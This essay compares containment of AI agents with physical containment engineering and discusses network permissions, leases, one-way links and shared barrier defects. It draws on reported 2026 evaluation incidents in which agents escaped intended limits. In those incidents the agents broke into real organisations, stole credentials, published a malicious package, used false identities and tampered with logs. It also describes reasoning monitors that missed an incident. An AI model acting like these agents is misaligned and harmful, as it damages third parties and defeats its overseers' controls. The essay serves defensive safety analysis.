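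Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers tests in which a configuration error left internet access open. The prompts stated that the models had no access, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the contractor that built the tests, knew that they did. Anthropic later found another incident, for a total of four in seven runs.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that got past a boundary the company had tested and validated, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data.

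| | AISI | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did anyone intend to open the internet? | Yes, so that agents could download tools | No | No |
| How agents reached it | An approved opening | A configuration error | A boundary failed |
| What followed | An agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press for approval, which a maintainer refused | Agents broke into real organisations' systems and in some cases took credentials and data | Agents took credentials and some private data |
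| What the testers changed | Internet access now needs a justification, and the institute is adding finer network controls and live monitoring | Partners' hacking tests have no internet by default, and someone checks this before each test | Stronger isolation, so that one compromised program or service can't open the internet by itself |

Checking that the path was closed would have helped Anthropic, but a stronger boundary wouldn't have, because nobody had closed the path. OpenAI had tested its boundary and needed a stronger one. AISI needed a narrower exception, and its new rule brings these tests closer to default-deny.

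These are a few events under unusual conditions, and AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. Outsiders have checked only part of the evidence. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic has agreed to a METR investigation of its own incidents.

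### What can pass through an opening

A steam pipe has a fixed bore, so an engineer can calculate the most steam that could escape through it. A software permission, by contrast, lets the agent use every function it can reach through it. AISI's agents needed internet access to download tools, but the same connection let them post code, create accounts and send files to strangers. The allowlist entry that let files leave Cowork also allowed more than its intended use.

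The effect of a permission also depends on which model is using it. Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs at AISI, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. Most of the actions belonged to one connected line of activity, so these figures don't reliably rank the models. Still, upgrading an agent's model may change what the agent can do with every permission it already has.

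Containment engineers can add up leaks because a hole half the size lets out roughly half as much air. Permissions don't scale this way, since a stolen password may open an empty folder or a whole database. A budget that adds up permissions therefore depends on someone's estimate of what each one gives access to.

An agent can also mistake access for authorisation. In one incident Anthropic analysed, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because the test network could reach it and its name matched the fictional target's. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often.

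### Tests find only the openings someone tries

In a leak test of a whole containment building, air pressure pushes on every part of the wall at once. Software has no equivalent test, so a tester has to try each route around the permissions, and a route that nobody tries stays unknown.

Suppose a tester makes 1,000 attempts to get out of a sandbox and all of them fail. The tester can be 95% confident that attempts of that kind succeed less than about 0.3% of the time. But if the true rate were 0.3%, the chance of at least one success in the next 1,000 attempts would be

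1 − 0.997<sup>1,000</sup> ≈ 95%.

Testers may run a hacking exercise thousands of times, so even this clean record isn't very reassuring.

Reviewing records afterwards has a similar limit, because it can miss break-ins. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs and found six that had led to break-ins. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had only about a 4% chance of including any of them. Before the incidents, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The first search also missed the transcripts of the fourth incident, which dated from January 2026, and Anthropic didn't come across them until August.

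Software permissions also have to restrain agents that become more capable over time, whereas a containment building has to withstand a calculated peak pressure that doesn't rise as technology improves. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and, by its own account, didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

Anthropic now asks its testing partners to have the model itself look for ways out of the sandbox before a test, under close supervision and without internet access. The tester is then as skilled as the agent, although a model may miss a way out during this trial and find it in a later run.

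### Agents that keep looking for a way through

Unlike steam behind a valve, an agent may try one route after another and learn from each failure. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic reports that in one of them, a model that couldn't reach its intended target scanned roughly 9,000 others online. Such an agent can concentrate on the weakest opening, so one bad permission may matter more than the total.

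A task that the agent can't complete seems to act a little like pressure. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed through an unauthorised channel. In some of AISI's runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. But AISI also saw unsanctioned actions in runs where the agent had the instructions it needed, so difficulty is only part of the cause.

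An owner can therefore reduce the danger without changing the barrier, by making sure the task is solvable and the agent can stop when it isn't. AISI and Anthropic now want testers to check this beforehand, and OpenAI is training its models to report broken tasks or stop safely.

### When two barriers share a defect

The two-valve rule for containment, like two-party approval, depends on the two safeguards failing independently. If two barriers each fail once in 1,000 uses and the failures are independent, both fail with probability

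1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in a million.

Now suppose that a tenth of each barrier's failures have a cause that disables both. The shared failures alone have probability

1/10 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 10,000,

or 100 in a million. The independent failures add about 1 in a million, so the pair fails about a hundred times as often as it would without the shared cause. A third barrier with the same weakness would only bring the figure down from about 101 in a million to 100.

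Reactor parts can also share causes of failure, such as a bad batch of oil. But two valves of the same make wear differently, whereas copies of a program have exactly the same flaws. In a summary with the same title as the METR report, Greenblatt (2026) says the OpenAI incident involved about 1,200 agents, all in separate sandboxes. That many sandboxes of one design give little more protection against a flaw in the design than a single sandbox, especially if the agents act alike.

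Organisations can also share a defect when they rely on the same contractor's settings. Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all disclosed hacking incidents in tests that the contractor Irregular oversaw. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed a misunderstanding over how to set up the isolation controls and said the firm fixed it the same day.

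In Anthropic's tests, one misunderstanding weakened two layers of protection. The network was open, but the prompt told the model it was closed, which made it easier for the model to treat real systems as part of a simulation. In July, Anthropic largely accepted the models' statements that they believed the systems were simulated. After further experiments, it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it.

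The company now asks testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". An instruction still applies when the network is misconfigured.

A monitor can also repeat an agent's mistakes. Anthropic tested new monitors that read agents' written reasoning after a run. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to conclude that nothing was real. Monitors that block actions during a run caught the incidents reliably.

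The model's own restraint is a weak second barrier. In a simulated test that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. If a network boundary fails once in 1,000 uses and the model behind it then takes such an action 30% of the time, both barriers fail in about three of every 10,000 uses. The test was deliberately harsh, so the rate of harmful actions in ordinary work is probably much lower.

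### What closing access can't undo

Physical barriers have part of this problem too, since closing a valve doesn't bring back steam that has already escaped. But escaped steam disperses, and the plant has less left to lose. A copy of a database is as good as the original, and the owner still has all the data, so the copying is easy to miss. The two affected organisations that Anthropic first managed to reach hadn't noticed the break-ins.

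An agent can also use stolen information to gain further access. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour. In that time 15 real systems ran it, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to get into a security company's database. The registry removed the package automatically, but that couldn't revoke the leaked credentials.

At AISI, one agent left public notes and accounts that later agents found and used. The institute ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the first alert. It then had to work with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and to notify the users they had contacted.

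Owners can make some stolen information useless, for example by changing a password, but they can't do that with a medical record or a trade secret.

### What software does better

A software lease expires automatically, so it doesn't need an operator standing by, as an open containment valve does. If AISI had given agents a one-hour lease on internet access to download tools, it might have prevented much of the activity, which took place between 25 and 28 July. An hour can still be too long, as in the case of the malicious package.

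Software can also allow or block each call separately, whereas a pipe can't admit only the water that one task needs. For example, a proxy could let an agent download a named tool but block it from posting code on the same website.

Investigators can search the records of an AI agent's past runs and rerun them with changes, which they can't do with steam that has passed through a pipe. Anthropic searched about 481 million old transcripts for signs of internet access and had a model review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. This found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. The company could also restart a run from a chosen point, change the evidence given to the model and see whether it acted differently.

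Greenblatt reports that agents in the OpenAI incident tried to tamper with logs. Even a complete log can mislead a reader who takes the agent's stated reasons at face value, as Anthropic did in July.

Engineers can sometimes prove that a small enforcement program follows its rules. If a gate's decision depends on ten yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the lease is still valid and whether the address is on the allowlist, a computer can check all 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 combinations almost instantly. Nobody can check every case for a language model or for a rubber seal that ages.

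Such a proof covers only the gate, so the guarantee holds only if every request passes through the gate, as with the budget on authority. Even a flawless gate wouldn't have stopped the agents in Irregular's tests if nobody had configured it to block internet access.

### Who draws nuclear analogies, and who disputes them

Most published comparisons between AI and nuclear technology concern weapons and international politics. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for governing AI from nuclear history. These works cover the early development of powerful technologies, international security, international institutions and domestic safety regulation.

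Some of the proposals Hatz discusses copy nuclear institutions quite closely. Altman and co-authors suggest an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", modelled on Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace", would have countries regulate advanced AI, share its benefits and restrict non-participants' access to essential inputs such as computing hardware. Hendrycks and colleagues adapt nuclear deterrence, arguing that the threat of attacks on AI infrastructure could discourage a country from seeking dominance through superintelligent AI.

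Ding's work is closer to access control. Ding uses past nuclear safety cooperation to judge proposals such as "permissive action links" for AI. A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from using a nuclear weapon without an authorisation code. Ding found that countries need a lot of trust to share complex safety technology, because each side risks exposing sensitive information.

Critics including Kaushik, Klyman and Piliero, Sepasspour, and Stewart argue that AI and nuclear weapons are too different to compare. AI has uses throughout the economy, whereas nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology. AI is also digital and hard to detect, private organisations do much of the research, and its development is fast and uncertain. Hatz replies that these differences can make a comparison valuable, since we can learn from finding out why a nuclear policy would fail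 for AI.

Some of these objections matter little for permissions. Whether AI resembles a bomb, for example, has no bearing on whether an agent should have write access to a payroll table. The objections about AI's many uses and fast development still apply, because a permission also has many uses and a better model can exploit more of them. Hatz's reply applies too. The leakage budget is worth studying even though no one can measure a permission's leakage, because it shows what an owner would have to estimate instead.

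### Restoring a physical barrier

An owner can address these differences by restoring some of the physical barrier, running the agent on a network with no outside connection or with only a one-way link. The link has a transmitter on one side, a receiver on the other, and no hardware for sending anything back, so even an attacker who controls all the software on the receiving side can't send data out through it.

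AISI could have copied tools onto an isolated network through a link that only carried data in. An agent there couldn't have posted code or written to a maintainer. But the testers would have had to guess which tools the agents would need, and a wrong guess could have made a solvable task impossible.

A one-way link adds the most protection when it backs up a software barrier, because the two have few defects in common. A configuration error can open a firewall, but it can't add the transmitter that a one-way link lacks. In the earlier example, if the barriers shared only a hundredth of their failures instead of a tenth, both would fail about 11 times in a million instead of 101.

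The one-way link restricts the direction of traffic but not its content. An inward link can still deliver a prompt injection, and a copied database can leave through an outward link as easily as a report can. Someone could also bypass the link with an ordinary cable, so an inspector still has to check the room.

Many agents can't work behind a one-way link. A cloud repair agent has to read measurements and send commands, and any agent that uses a model on a remote server needs traffic in both directions. Anthropic's rules for testing partners allow one outside connection, to the service that runs the model, and require the keys for that service to stay outside the sandbox. Software still enforces this limit, but there is much less to check than with an open internet connection.

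Isolation can also make a test less informative. According to Bloomberg, Lahav and AISI have both argued that controlled access to realistic online environments, including the internet, may be the best way to test some models' hacking abilities. This is a reasonable argument for an exception in a particular test, but not for internet access by default. When a test of an unreleased model needs internet access, Anthropic says it will work with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that exceeds its declared scope.
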